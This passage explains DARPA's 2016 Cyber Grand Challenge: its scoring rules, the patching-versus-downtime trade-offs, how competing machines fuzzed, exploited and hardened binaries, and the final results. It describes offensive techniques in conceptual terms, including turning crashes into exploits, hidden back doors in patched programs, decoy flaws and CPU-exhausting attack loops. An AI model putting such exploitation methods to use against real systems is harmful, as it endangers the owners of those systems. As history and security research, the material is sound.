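During the round of downtime, opponents could download the patch and look for flaws in it. DARPA called this consensus evaluation and cited Shannon's maxim that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system. Karger and Schell had made a similar argument about Multics. In the qualifier, opponents did not examine patches. The referee tested them with attacks prepared for the original programs, so a patch could do well by rearranging the program's memory without removing the flaw. Team Shellphish found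 such tricks extremely effective. In the final, an opponent could study the rearranged program and adjust its attack.

### The formula

The qualifier and the final used the same basic formula for each challenge:

score = availability × security × evaluation

In the qualifier, a team's total was the sum of its scores on all the challenges that counted. In the final, it was the sum of its scores across challenges and rounds. Availability measured how well the patched program still worked, security measured how well it resisted attack, and evaluation rewarded the machine's own attacks.

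| Term | Qualifier | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1, the lower of a performance score and a functionality score | The same, with stricter limits on performance; 0 during the round of downtime |
| Security | 0 if the patch stopped none of the authors' PoVs; otherwise 1 + (R + C)/2 | 2 if no opponent's PoV worked in that round; otherwise 1 |
| Evaluation | 2 if the machine's PoV worked on the original program; otherwise 1 | 1 + x/6, where x is the number of opponents it successfully attacked |

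Each challenge's author supplied a generator that could produce thousands of functionality tests, each with a way to check the program's answer. The functionality score depended on the share of tests that the patched program passed, and it fell faster than that share did. The performance score depended on the largest increase in running time, memory use or file size, with file size counting for a quarter as much as the others. In the qualifier, a patch could add up to 10% to running time and memory use and up to 40% to file size without penalty, but doubling the running time or memory use reduced availability to zero. The final reduced the allowances to 5% and 20% and also counted delays caused by a team's network filters.

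The sources disagree about the baseline the referee used to judge a patched program. Price and colleagues describe it as the original program. DARPA says in its FAQ that it was a version a human expert had already patched, which would mean the referee compared the machines' patches with a repair known to be possible.

In the qualifier's security term, R is the share of the challenge author's PoVs that the patch stopped. C is 1 if no team's PoV worked against the patch and 0 if any did. Suppose a patch stopped one of the author's two PoVs, but another team's PoV worked against it. Its security score would be 1 + (0.5 + 0)/2 = 1.25. If its availability was 0.9 and the machine had also supplied a working PoV, the score for the challenge would be 0.9 × 1.25 × 2 = 2.25 out of a possible 4.

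In the final, a machine scored about 2.4 (0.9 × 2 × 1.33) for a service in a round if the service had an availability of 0.9, nobody broke into it, and the machine successfully attacked two of its six opponents.

### Four aims behind the scoring

Price and colleagues multiplied the terms so that a team would need all three skills. A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so adding them would have let a team earn security points by breaking its own services. They list four goals for the scoring: fairness, resistance to collusion, real-world relevance and automatic evaluation.

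To keep the contest fair, the referee scored only what a machine submitted, not how the machine had produced it. A patch could lose points for using too much memory, but machines could use any method to find or repair flaws. DARPA also made sure nobody could choose the random numbers in the final, which determined the secret bytes and the timing of the functionality tests, among other things. DARPA and the seven teams each contributed a phrase, and a public formula combined all eight into the starting value for the random number generators. DARPA published a scrambled record of its own phrase a week before the teams' deadline, so it could not change the phrase after seeing theirs.

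Automatic evaluation was necessary because machines could submit far more material than human judges could examine, and it shaped what DARPA was willing to measure. In its FAQ, DARPA declined to define a software flaw and said only that an input proves one when the referee's instruments detect its effect. DARPA could not fairly reward teams for each distinct flaw, because deciding whether two PoVs exploit the same flaw takes human judgement, a difficulty Klees and colleagues later had when counting crashes. A machine that had found one buffer overflow could have submitted thousands of PoVs that put different bytes into the same buffer, so the qualifier accepted only one PoV per program.

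Collusion was a particular worry in the qualifier, which was online and open to many teams. The FAQ describes several ways a dishonest team might gain by registering extra teams under other names. For example, the extra teams could submit patches containing flaws that only someone with a secret key could trigger, and the main team could then claim credit for attacking them. For this reason, a PoV in the qualifier earned the same credit however many patches it broke.

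Alternatively, the extra teams could submit PoVs that all contained a secret marker. The main team's patches would block any input with the marker and appear to resist many attacks without fixing anything. The rule that a patch had to stop at least one of the challenge author's own PoVs guarded against this. The final did award more points for attacking more opponents. DARPA presumably thought this was safe because only seven teams were left and it had already dealt with them all for months.

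The designers tried to make the contest relevant to real software by reproducing the pressures on people who run it. Many security products have failed to attract users because they slow systems down. The 5% allowance in the final came from an industry standard, for which Price and colleagues cite the rules of a Microsoft security prize. The round of downtime imitated having to take a service offline to install a patch.

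Price and colleagues admit that some of these choices worked badly. They measured the delay from network filters in elapsed time, so small variations in how the referee's computers scheduled work could distort the results for services that finished quickly. They got repeatable measurements only after moving all their equipment to a different operating system and tuning it carefully. They also withheld details of the performance measurements, partly to stop teams from exploiting them. Teams had to infer these details from practice sessions, and some got them wrong. The designers now recommend telling competitors exactly what the referee measures.

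### What each strategy could earn

Before settling on the formula, the designers looked for ways to score well without advancing automated defence. They considered a balanced machine, one that only defends, one that only attacks and one that does nothing. The table gives each machine's score for one challenge, assuming every patch and PoV works perfectly. The scores for the final also assume a single opponent that does nothing, as Price and colleagues do, and leave out the round of downtime.

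| Strategy | Qualifier | One round of the final |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Defence only | 2 | 2 |
| Offence only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

In the qualifier, a machine that only attacked earned nothing, and so did one that returned the original program, because the author's PoVs still worked against it. A machine that only defended could earn half the maximum score, so teams that were better at repair than attack could still reach the final.

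The final no longer used the authors' PoVs. The designers expected patches to change in response to attacks, and a PoV prepared in advance would probably stop working after the first round. Without them, the security score depended entirely on whether opponents exploited the service. A machine that did nothing earned a security score of 2 for each service in every round when nobody exploited it, and 1 when somebody did. Against the idle opponent in the table, a patch adds nothing to the score, and the balanced machine does no better than the one that only attacks.

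### When a patch was worth its cost

A machine in the final therefore had to decide whether a service was likely enough to come under successful attack to justify a round of downtime. Suppose the service stays in play for ten rounds and the machine has no PoV against it. The scoring interface multiplied scores by 100, so an unpatched service earned 200 points in a safe round and 100 in a round when someone exploited it. If p is the chance that someone exploits it in a given round, leaving it alone for ten rounds yields on average

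10 × (200 − 100p) = 2000 − 1000p

A patch costs one round with no points. If it then stops every attack and leaves the service with availability a, the other nine rounds yield

9 × 200a = 1800a

Patching raises the score only if 1800a > 2000 − 1000p, or p > 2 − 1.8a, where a is the patched service's availability and p is the share of rounds in which someone would exploit the unpatched service. The threshold for p is 0.2 if the patch doesn't reduce availability, and 0.38 if availability falls to 0.9. If availability falls below about 0.56, the patch loses points even if someone would otherwise have exploited the service in every round.

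A longer run makes patching more attractive, because the lost round matters less. Over twenty rounds, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.29. But a machine did not know how long a challenge would last. Even if it submitted a patch as early as the rules allowed, a new service ran unpatched for two rounds. On a ten-round challenge, the decision therefore affects only the last eight rounds, and the thresholds rise to 0.25 and 0.425.

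The calculation assumes that the chance of attack is the same in every round, that the unpatched service has perfect availability, and that the machine gets the patch right the first time. A second patch would cause a second round of downtime. The calculation also leaves out the machine's own attacks. Including them would not change the thresholds if the machine could successfully attack the same number of opponents in every round, because its evaluation score would multiply both totals by the same amount.

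It also counts only the machine's own points, although prizes depended on rank. Each opponent that exploited a service raised its own evaluation score by one sixth, which was worth up to 33 points per round. A patch that stopped the attack denied a rival those points, so a machine trying to win had reason to patch at a somewhat lower value of p.

A machine could also wait to patch a service until an opponent exploited it. Suppose the attack would then succeed in every remaining round. If r rounds remain after the machine submits a patch, leaving the service alone yields 100r points and a perfect patch yields 200(r − 1), so patching scores more if at least three rounds remain. The same is true at availability 0.9. Price and colleagues considered waiting the best approach when few services are successfully attacked, but it requires the machine to recognise a successful attack. The referee reported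 crashes in a machine's own services, but Team Shellphish point out that a crash did not necessarily mean an exploit. The competing machines proved only 20 of the 82 challenges vulnerable, so patching the other 62 probably did little except lose points.

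## How did the competing machines find, prove and patch flaws?

Shellphish's Mechanical Phish is the best documented of the seven machines in the final, because the team released all of its code after the contest. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that about a dozen people built the machine in just over three months, and that none had built a cyber reasoning system before. They built on angr, a symbolic executor from the team's university lab, which made up some 70,000 of the machine's roughly 100,000 lines of code.

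Mayhem and Xandra are useful to compare. ForAllSecure built Mayhem, and the software company GrammaTech built Xandra with the University of Virginia. DARPA gave each team 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores. Nearly everything published about how these machines worked internally comes from their builders.

### Finding a crash

Static analysis was of little use to Shellphish because a warning about suspicious code would earn no points without an input that proved the flaw. The team instead combined the fuzzer AFL and the binary analysis tool angr in Driller, which uses symbolic execution when fuzzing stops reaching new code.

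Suppose a program does nothing useful unless its input starts with a fixed password. AFL soon explores everything that happens when the password is wrong, then stops reaching new code. Driller passes AFL's saved inputs to angr, which follows each one through the program. At every branch, angr checks whether AFL has gone the other way. If it hasn't, the constraint solver looks for an input that would, and so works out the password. The new input joins AFL's queue, and AFL varies it to explore the code behind the check. Because angr only examines branches off paths AFL has already found, the number of paths stays manageable.

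Treating the input bytes as unknowns in every calculation is slow, so Driller keeps each byte at its real value while angr follows the path. Angr can then determine exactly which memory the program reads and writes. It treats the bytes as unknowns only when it reaches a branch that AFL has not taken.

Team Shellphish also changed how AFL ran the challenge programs. They made DECREE's random-number call return the same values every time, so that an input always took the same route through the program and AFL could tell whether a change to the input had made a difference. Without randomness, a program behaves identically until it first reads input, so AFL could start every run from a snapshot taken at that point and skip the start-up work. The machine also took seed inputs from recorded network traffic. This traffic included the referee's functionality tests, which exercised parts of a program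 that a fuzzer might never reach. It could also contain an opponent's exploit, which could lead AFL straight to the faulty code.

In the team's test on 126 programs from the qualifier, Driller reportedly crashed 77, compared with 68 for AFL alone and 16 for angr alone. (Klees and colleagues cite the same figures for AFL and angr.) On these numbers, adding symbolic execution to a fuzzer gained nine programs, or about 13%, so AFL accounted for most of the crashes. An early prototype crashed only 42 programs in the qualifier itself.

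Mayhem ended up with a similar mixture of techniques. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, recalls that his group had considered symbolic execution the promising technique, but learned during the contest that looking for a single best technique was a mistake. Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%, but these shares credit only the tool that finally triggered each bug. Often the symbolic executor had reached a promising part of the program first and handed it to the fuzzer, so 33% probably understates its contribution. Mayhem also searched near each crash, on the theory that another bug was likely to be nearby.

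Xandra relied more on fuzzing speed. GrammaTech said after the final that the machine ran 210 groups of fuzzers, which together could make 1.8 million test runs per second. At that rate, blind guessing would find the four letters OPEN in the toy program from the discussion of fuzzing in about 40 minutes on average, if the whole machine did nothing else. Guessing an eight-byte value would still take more than 300,000 years, so hardware alone can't get a fuzzer past long checks.

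### A flaw that is hard to reach

Some flaws are easy to trigger but lie deep inside a program. John Berry of the company Cromulence built one of the final's challenges, CROMU_00076, around such a flaw. The program is a text game in which the player crosses a map, fights monsters and then meets a boss. A player who beats the boss can capture and rename it. The program has a 32-byte buffer for the name but keeps reading until the end of the line, so typing a longer name overflows the buffer.

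Getting to the prompt is much harder. The program generates a random map between 5 and 30 squares high and wide, then scatters obstacles, always leaving some path to the boss. The player moves one square at a time, and monsters attack at random along the way. A hidden phrase makes the player's first monster very strong but does not shorten the path. If the boss is 20 steps away, there are 4^20 sequences of 20 moves, or about a trillion, and few of them reach the boss.

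Coverage feedback probably helps very little here, because a step towards the boss runs much the same code as a step away from it. A symbolic executor that treats the moves as unknowns also has to deal with the trillion sequences. Berry thought a machine moving at random might succeed on a small map but would be unlikely to succeed on a large one.

Driller fixes the random numbers, so the map stays the same while AFL searches it. But the PoV has to work against an opponent's copy, which generates a different map, so it would have to read the map from the program's output and calculate a route to the boss. A person could find the way by looking at the map, but none of the exploit methods that Team Shellphish describe seems able to produce a PoV that does this.

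Four of the seven machines, including Mayhem, launched PoVs at the game between rounds 28 and 43, but every PoV failed. It isn't clear whether any of the machines reached the boss. Berry thought the remaining work was very straightforward for a machine that could reliably reach the naming prompt.

### From a crash to a PoV

Automatic exploit generation, in which a program builds exploits by itself, existed before the contest. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, describes the research system that the contest machine grew from. The research system supplied a working exploit with every bug it reported, which showed that the report was not a false alarm.

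Most bugs do not lead to a working exploit. Brumley's group ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and collected 2.6 million crashes, which came from 13,875 new bugs. Mayhem built 250 exploits that would give an attacker a command prompt, about one for every 55 bugs. The group put the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit.

When an input crashed a program, Mechanical Phish checked which registers and parts of memory the input controlled, and whether it could set them to useful values. It did not try to identify the programmer's mistake. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues illustrate this with a short function that reads a name into a 20-byte buffer and prints a greeting. Next to the buffer is the return address, where the processor continues when the function ends. A name that is too long overwrites this address, so the processor jumps to a meaningless location and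 the program crashes.

Driller can easily find this crash. A tool called Rex then uses angr to follow the crashing input, treating the name as unknown, and works out that the address the processor jumps to is bytes 21 to 24 of the name, so an attacker who chooses those four bytes controls where the program goes next.

Rex tried a list of methods, one after another, for turning this control into a PoV. If the input also controlled a second register, Rex could set both to the referee's numbers and produce a Type 1 PoV, the controlled crash. If it did not, Rex could put a few instructions of its own into the input and direct the processor to them, which could then set the register or send out secret bytes. Rex also had methods for programs whose defenders had blocked the more direct ones.

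The referee supplied its two numbers only when an attack began, so Rex could not write the final input in advance. Each PoV therefore carried a small constraint solver that computed the input during the attack. The solver also helped with programs that required a correct answer before continuing, such as the product of two random numbers. Rex recorded that the answer depended on the program's output, and the PoV read the printed numbers and solved for the answer.

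A simpler tool, PovFuzzer, altered a crashing input one byte at a time and tracked how the registers changed. It failed if the program did anything complicated to the input, such as multiplying it. But it was much faster than Rex, and it did not use angr, so it served as a fallback when angr had a bug.

Some programs leaked secret bytes without crashing, and AFL would not save those inputs as failures. Searching the output for secret bytes was unreliable because challenge authors tended to disguise the leak, for instance by combining each byte with another value. A third tool, Colorguard, ran the program on inputs that AFL had marked as interesting and treated only the secret page as unknown. It then used the solver to check whether someone who saw the output could calculate four consecutive secret bytes. If so, the machine had a Type 2 PoV. According to Davidson's *A League of Extraordinary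 Machines*, Xandra had a similar design, with a quick exploit finder, a symbolic one and a detector for the secret page.

In the final, Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but built exploits for only 15. Programming errors account for part of the gap. For example, one misplaced check made PovFuzzer skip every challenge that consisted of several cooperating programs. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also blame the method. A human attacker often uses other features of a program to arrange its memory before triggering the bug. Mechanical Phish could not go back and do this, so for some flaws it depended on the fuzzer happening to find a crash in which the memory was already arranged correctly.

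### Hardening a program and fixing a flaw

A machine could protect a program with a targeted patch, which repairs one known flaw, or with generic hardening, which makes common kinds of flaw harder to exploit anywhere in the program. Hardening has the large advantage of working on flaws the machine has not found.

Mechanical Phish relied on hardening in the final. In the greeting function, for example, its patching tool, Patcherex, scrambled the return address with a random number chosen when the program started, and unscrambled it just before the processor used it. A long name would still overwrite the address, but unscrambling would turn the attacker's destination into an unpredictable one. The program would then crash without the attacker controlling it, which earned an opponent nothing. This would probably protect CROMU_00076 too, even if the machine had never reached the boss. Other changes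 moved the program's working memory by a random amount, restricted where the program could jump and stopped it from sending out four consecutive bytes of the secret page.

Each of these protections makes the program do extra work, so Patcherex left some functions unprotected to stay within the 5% allowance. It skipped functions that did not use a buffer in their working memory. It also skipped functions that more than five others called, because the team assumed these were standard utilities and unlikely to have bugs. The team accepted that this assumption might be wrong, because protecting functions that run so often would usually add too much work.

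The team then recovered most of the lost speed by optimising the programs, which means making their code more efficient. Compilers normally do this as they translate code, but DARPA's authors had mostly left this step out. Patcherex did some of the optimisation itself, and many of its hardened programs ran as fast as the originals. Defenders of ordinary software could seldom do this, since developers usually optimise what they ship. In Shellphish's tests, heavily optimised programs were also significantly harder to patch without breaking them.

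Shellphish had used targeted patches in the qualifier. A tool called CGrex ran a crashing input, found the instruction that failed and inserted a check before it that made the program exit quietly if the instruction was about to use forbidden memory. CGrex repeated this until none of the known inputs caused a crash. The flaw remained, but the patch scored well because the qualifier's referee looked for crashes. At least one other finalist had simply replaced each crashing instruction with an exit. For the final, Shellphish planned better targeted patches but did not finish them, because it was short of people and worried about replacing the same program repeatedly, with a round of downtime each time.

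Mayhem used both kinds of protection, first hardening the whole program and then adding safety checks around specific bugs once it had found them. Xandra did the same. Its attacking side passed the places where programs had crashed to its defence, which used them to make what Davidson calls point patches.

Xandra's hardening depended on rewriting compiled programs efficiently. According to *Zipr*, which describes Xandra's rewriting tool, the leading rewriters kept a copy of the original code inside the new program. This at least doubled the file's size, far exceeding the contest's 20% allowance. Zipr did not need the extra copy, which left room for two protections. Xandra rearranged each program's code, so that an exploit written for the original would use the wrong locations. It also made the program check that the destination carried an approved marker before many of its jumps. Xandra left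 out the check wherever it could prove mathematically that a jump was safe.

Poor patches had already proved damaging in the qualifier. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the company's machine found vulnerabilities in 65 of the 131 programs and rewrote 94, yet finished ninth and missed the final. Shellphish qualified with 42 crashes and 49 protected programs. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues recall that one of the teams with the most crashes failed to qualify because its patches performed badly, and they may well mean Trail of Bits.

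Later research suggests that targeted repair could do more than the finalists achieved. *Automatically Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Binary Programs via Partially Recompilable Decompilation* (2022) describes a method that translates suspect functions back into something like source code, applies repair tools designed for source code and puts the result back into the program. Two such tools together dealt with 85 of 148 defects in the contest's programs, including 20 that the winning machine had failed to patch. Working on single functions was essential, because between 70% and 89% of functions could be translated in both directions, compared with 1.7% of whole programs. A person can also read and correct the repaired code, which is hard to do with a change to raw machine instructions.

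### Testing the patch

A patch can break the program it is meant to protect. Patcherex prepared up to three versions of each patched program. For the safest, it inserted detours into the existing code, which made the program slower and larger. For the second, it took the program apart completely and reassembled it with the protections built in. The third also included speed optimizations, and was the fastest version but the most likely to malfunction. Mechanical Phish chose the fastest version available.

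The machine did very little to check the patched program. During development, the team had found that fewer than 2% of its patched programs broke or became too slow. Its measurements of running time also differed from DARPA's by about 10%, twice the allowed slowdown, so further performance tests seemed pointless. In the final, the machine checked only that a patched program did not crash when given a few trivial inputs, such as a single letter or some blank lines. It then submitted the program and monitored the scores the referee sent back.

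The practice programs had been a poor guide to the new ones, so this confidence was misplaced. Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 challenges but later had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much.

Mayhem tested its patches more thoroughly. As soon as it received a program, it began generating inputs and recording how the original handled them. It replayed these inputs on every patched version to check for changes in behaviour or speed, then used the results to choose among several candidates. Such tests can catch a change in behaviour only if one of the generated inputs triggers it. On CROMU_00076, for instance, if no input reached the boss, the tests would not show that a patch had broken the naming prompt.

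### Why teams left each other's patches alone

Shellphish decided that looking for flaws in opponents' patched programs was too dangerous, even though the rules allowed it. A patched program could contain anything its owner chose, including code meant to damage the tools used to analyse it.

Mechanical Phish's patches included code to hinder opponents' analysis. An unusual calculation made QEMU, the emulator in which several teams ran programs, hang forever. It also froze the display the organisers used to show the contest to the audience. Other instructions rewrote themselves as they ran or created huge numbers of paths to defeat symbolic execution. A fake leak and a fake back door were meant to make opposing machines waste time on PoVs that would never work.

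Shellphish also hid a real back door in Mechanical Phish's patched programs, because opponents could submit those programs as their own. Opening it required the answer to a puzzle. Mechanical Phish had calculated all the answers beforehand, but an opponent's PoV could not do so in the ten seconds it had, so in practice only Mechanical Phish could use the back door.

Shellphish therefore ran its heavy analysis only on the original programs. It inspected opponents' versions only briefly, mainly to correct the memory addresses in its exploits when a patch had changed them, and knew of no team that did more. Xandra may have done more, since Davidson's diagram of the machine shows competitors' patched programs among its inputs, and his slides mention keeping trusted and untrusted work on separate servers.

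Davidson reports that opponents got past Xandra's defences only once, on one service in one round. This is weaker evidence for hardening if hardly anyone studied the patched programs closely, because most of the failed attacks were then probably written for the originals. Scrambled addresses and rearranged code are good at stopping such attacks, but a patient attacker who examined the patched program might have done better.

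### Keeping the machine running

The machines had to do all of this unattended for about ten hours. Mechanical Phish consisted of many small programs that communicated only through a central database. One of them, Meister, listed the jobs worth doing, such as fuzzing a new challenge or turning a crash into a PoV, and gave each a priority. It started the highest-priority jobs first until the servers were full, and stopped less important jobs when more important ones appeared. Jobs on challenges that DARPA had withdrawn had no priority.

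Most of Mechanical Phish's components kept no information of their own, so one that crashed could restart on another server. The database was the exception, so the team ran five copies of it on five servers and could switch to a spare if the main one failed. In tests, the system continued to exploit and patch programs with up to two thirds of its servers down.

Xandra achieved much the same with a shared pool of tasks. Each server took a new task when it finished the last, which spread the work evenly and meant that losing a server did little harm. According to Davidson's slides, the machine devoted 80% of its resources to attack, 10% to defence and 10% to management. Mayhem shifted its effort during the game towards programs in which it kept finding bugs.

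The seven teams had few chances to rehearse. They shared one DARPA practice system, which connected to each machine without warning for about half an hour, or five rounds. One session began while Shellphish's database was offline, and team members kept the machine going by starting components by hand and recording the results on paper. The sessions were too short to reveal faults that took hours to develop.

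A programming error stopped Mechanical Phish from analysing network traffic after the first 15 rounds. Every minute, the component that collected traffic tried to download everything recorded since the start of the game. As the recordings grew, the job began to exceed its time limit. Spare servers could not help, because they all ran the same faulty code.

### Deciding what to submit

Each machine also needed a strategy module to decide which PoVs and patches to use. Xandra's module, GameMaster, could withdraw patches as well as submit them. Mayhem weighed a patch's measured overhead against the risk of attack. According to Brumley, if a patch added 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the original program unless it detected a likely attack.

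Mechanical Phish's module, Scriba, attacked as early and as often as the rules allowed, even though a victim could record and copy the exploit. Holding back would make sense only against an opponent that did not already have an exploit for the same program, and the machine could not reliably tell which opponents had one.

Mechanical Phish could not reliably recognise attacks on its own services, so its team, Shellphish, considered patching a program only after the machine had an exploit for it, on the theory that other machines would soon find the same flaw. A few hours before the final, the team decided to patch everything. In a challenge's second round, Scriba, the machine's submission component, sent a patch immediately if no exploit was ready. Otherwise it waited one round so that the exploit could run before opponents saw the patch. If the referee's feedback on a patch fell below a set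 level, Scriba restored the original program and never patched it again.

The choice rested on an estimate that opponents would exploit about 70% of the challenges, roughly the share that machines had crashed in the qualifier. At that rate, a round of downtime would usually be worth accepting. But a PoV that counted in the final was much harder to produce than a crash. Scriba's rules responded to how each patch performed, but none lowered the estimate if few attacks came.

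## What did the 2016 final show about attack and defence at machine speed?

Team Shellphish, which built Mechanical Phish, had expected opponents to exploit about 70% of the challenges, but the seven machines together exploited only 20 of the 82, or 24%. Shellphish estimates that Mechanical Phish lost about 17,000 points because of downtime after its patches, but it still finished third and won $750,000. Mayhem, which won the $2 million first prize, patched only ten programs and made its last successful attack in round 49, about halfway through the final.

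### The scores

The table gives each machine's final score and two counts that Team Shellphish made from the game data. A successful attack is an exploit that worked against one service of one opponent in one round. A loss is a round in which at least one opponent exploited a given service. Davidson, whose university helped build Xandra, ranked the machines on attack, defence and availability. His attack and defence rankings, shown in brackets, match the order of the machines on the two counts.

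| Machine | Score | Successful attacks | Losses | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 187 (6th) | 160 (6th) | 1st |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 214 (4th) | 61 (1st) | 2nd |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 402 (1st) | 68 (2nd) | 5th |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 265 (3rd) | 87 (3rd) | 4th |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 392 (2nd) | 104 (4th) | 6th |
| Jima | 246,437 | 22 (7th) | 189 (7th) | 3rd |
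| Crspy | 236,248 | 210 (5th) | 127 (5th) | 7th |

Mayhem was sixth of seven in both attack and defence, and won because its services stayed up. If a service was down for a round in which nobody would have exploited it, the team lost 200 points. A successful attack earned at most 33, so a team needed at least six to make up for one round of downtime. Mechanical Phish made more than twice as many successful attacks as Mayhem, but it also submitted 107 replacement programs, partly because a timing error made it send different versions of the same patch in successive rounds.

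Mayhem's score was about 14% higher than Crspy's. Communications of the ACM reported a lead of less than 11%, which does not match the published scores, because the gap is 12.5% even as a share of Mayhem's total.

Mayhem might have won by much more. fuzyll (2016), a security specialist who had played a small part in an employer's entry before the qualifier, analysed the data that DARPA released for each round and concluded that Mayhem did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. In each of the 24 rounds from 71 to 94, it scored exactly what an idle machine would have scored. Mayhem was about 11,900 points ahead of an idle machine after round 35 and 11,542 ahead at the end, so it earned its whole advantage in the first 36 rounds and did slightly worse than an idle machine over the remaining 60.

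The order of the machines in the middle of the table means less. Team Shellphish compared availability scores in the first round of each challenge, when every machine was still running the original program. The averages should have been the same, but they ranged from 0.982 to 0.9985. By the team's calculation, swapping the luck of the best and worst machines would have closed a 3.2% gap in total score, which is larger than the gap between any two neighbours from second place to sixth. Shellphish had an interest in making this point because its own machine, Mechanical Phish, had the lowest average, but the calculation does not cast doubt on Mayhem's first place.

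### A machine that did nothing

Mayhem's idle spell led fuzyll to ask what a machine would have scored by doing nothing all day. For each challenge in each round, fuzyll gave this imaginary machine 100 points if any PoV had worked against any competitor, and 200 if none had. The total was 258,500, more than five of the seven real machines scored.

The calculation relies on the organisers' round scores, which fuzyll could not fully audit. It may also miss some PoVs that would have worked against a machine that never patched, because a PoV that failed against every competitor would not count, even if it failed only because they had all patched the flaw.

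In a stricter calculation, Team Shellphish treated the idle machine as exploited in every later round of a challenge once any machine had exploited that challenge. The idle machine would still have come third, with 255,678 points, 1,226 more than Mechanical Phish. The team doubted that many attacks were missing from the data, because Mayhem had patched so few programs that an exploit that worked on an original program would nearly always have had at least one target left.

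Neither calculation simulates the contest with an idle machine in it. An idle machine would have been an easy target, and opponents would have earned up to 33 points for each successful attack on it. In the calculation by Mechanical Phish's own team, about 37 more successful attacks would have put Mechanical Phish ahead of the idle machine. Doing nothing would clearly have been competitive, but it is therefore uncertain whether it would have won third prize.

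This is partly because of the scoring. Unlike the qualifier, the final did not use the challenge authors' own PoVs. If those PoVs had run in every round and always worked, an idle machine would have earned 100 points per challenge per round, or 142,200 in total. Price and colleagues write that using them might have given teams more reason to defend, and would have revealed more of the patching ability the machines had shown in the qualifier. fuzyll still considered the design solid and thought the result reflected how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines were.

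The data support that view of the machines. The idle machine's total implies that somebody exploited a challenge in 259 of the 1,422 combinations of challenge and round, or 18%. Those attacks fell on 20 challenges, or about 13 rounds each, and the average challenge was in play for about 17 rounds. A machine that patched a service after the first successful attack would therefore usually have had time to make up for the round of downtime. Few machines could do this, because most could not reliably tell when an attack had succeeded.

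Team Shellphish recalculated what its machine, Mechanical Phish, would have scored under other strategies. If it had never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched a program only after launching its own exploit against that program, it would have scored 271,506 and beaten Mayhem by about 1,500 points. Both figures assume that the other machines would have behaved the same way.

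Most of the other teams also lost points by defending, according to Davidson's estimates, though he does not explain how he calculated them. All seven machines lost points on challenges that nobody exploited, about 114,000 in total, and gained about 49,000 on the rest. Only Mayhem and Xandra gained points overall, 8,372 and 1,630 respectively, and they were also the only machines to outscore the idle one.

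Sometimes one bad patch damaged a machine's other services. After Mechanical Phish patched a program in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped sharply for two rounds. It responded by withdrawing those patches, which caused more downtime. In round 40 it scored 1,048 points, when an idle machine would have scored 2,900. Team Shellphish describe this as interference between the organisers' measurements of different services. Price and colleagues, who seem to be describing the same episode without naming the team, call it self-inflicted, because one program used so much processor time that it slowed the others on the same server. Rubeus scored even lower in round 27, with 744 points.

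### What the designers did not expect

DARPA let each machine filter its own network traffic, and the designers expected teams to move some of their defensive computation into the filters. According to Team Shellphish, only two teams used them. Their few filters were very simple and cut off connections whose data seemed to refer to the page of secret bytes. In interviews after the event, some teams told Price and colleagues that they could not predict how much a filter would slow their services and feared a heavy penalty.

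One team found a way to damage opponents beyond the points it took from them. After taking control of a program and leaking the secret bytes, the team's PoV sent the program into an endless loop. The loop used up processor time on the victim's server, which could slow other services there and lower their availability scores. The limit on PoVs per round did not prevent this, because the method needed no flood of traffic. Price and colleagues, who call it a "Type 3 PoV", did not measure whether it changed any scores, but they thought it could work because faulty patches had slowed servers similarly. A victim would also have had trouble finding the cause, since the service that slowed down might not be the one under attack.

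Decoys also worked. One team put an easy buffer overflow into most of its patched programs. The overflow was reachable in the environments that teams commonly used for analysis, but not on the contest's hardware, where one processor instruction behaved differently. Several machines launched PoVs against it, so some of them must have analysed their opponents' patched programs, although Shellphish knew of no team that had done so in depth. Price and colleagues found no case of a machine exploiting a flaw that an opponent's patch had introduced by accident. Shellphish and at least one other team hid back doors in their patches, but no machine deployed a program containing another team's back door.

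The designers also failed to get the narrow patches they wanted. They had penalised extra memory use and running time partly to encourage machines to repair the specific flaw instead of hardening the whole program. Because the challenge programs were so small that even a modest addition could be a large percentage increase, DARPA padded each one with an embedded document and a calculation that processed it. Before the final, teams could discover that neither was needed and remove them. The savings could offset the memory and time added by general hardening, and many patched programs used less memory or processor time than the originals.

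The teams presumably programmed these tricks in advance. The machines' own decisions during the game were often cruder. At least twice, for instance, the machine that sometimes guessed the secret bytes at random dropped an exploit that was already scoring and submitted one of its guesses instead.

### Famous bugs, repaired in minutes

Several challenges recreated well-known vulnerabilities to test whether such a machine could have found and repaired them at the time. According to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, six of the seven machines patched a recreation of the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that disabled 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003, and six proved it. Six also patched the recreation of Heartbleed, a flaw that had exposed the memory of secure web servers, but only one proved it. Davidson says machines identified and patched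 these flaws, and one in the mail program Sendmail, in under five minutes.

This was very fast compared with the response to the real Heartbleed, which DARPA (2016) notes went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years and left an estimated half a million secure servers vulnerable. But the machines had an easier task, because they had small programs to search and their builders knew that each one contained a flaw. They could also deploy a patch without finding the flaw. At least five machines protected the Heartbleed program without proving the vulnerability, and general hardening may have been enough. Under the rules, no patch could go live until about 17 minutes after a new program appeared.

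The Sendmail challenge, based on a bug in a routine called crackaddr, impressed the organisers most. One of the event's commentators called it "the Everest of program analysis". Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, told Communications of the ACM that researchers had published papers on why automated tools could not find the bug. One machine found it, worked out how to reach it and proved it. Walker had an interest in the contest's success, but the machine's proof had to pass the same referee's check as any other.

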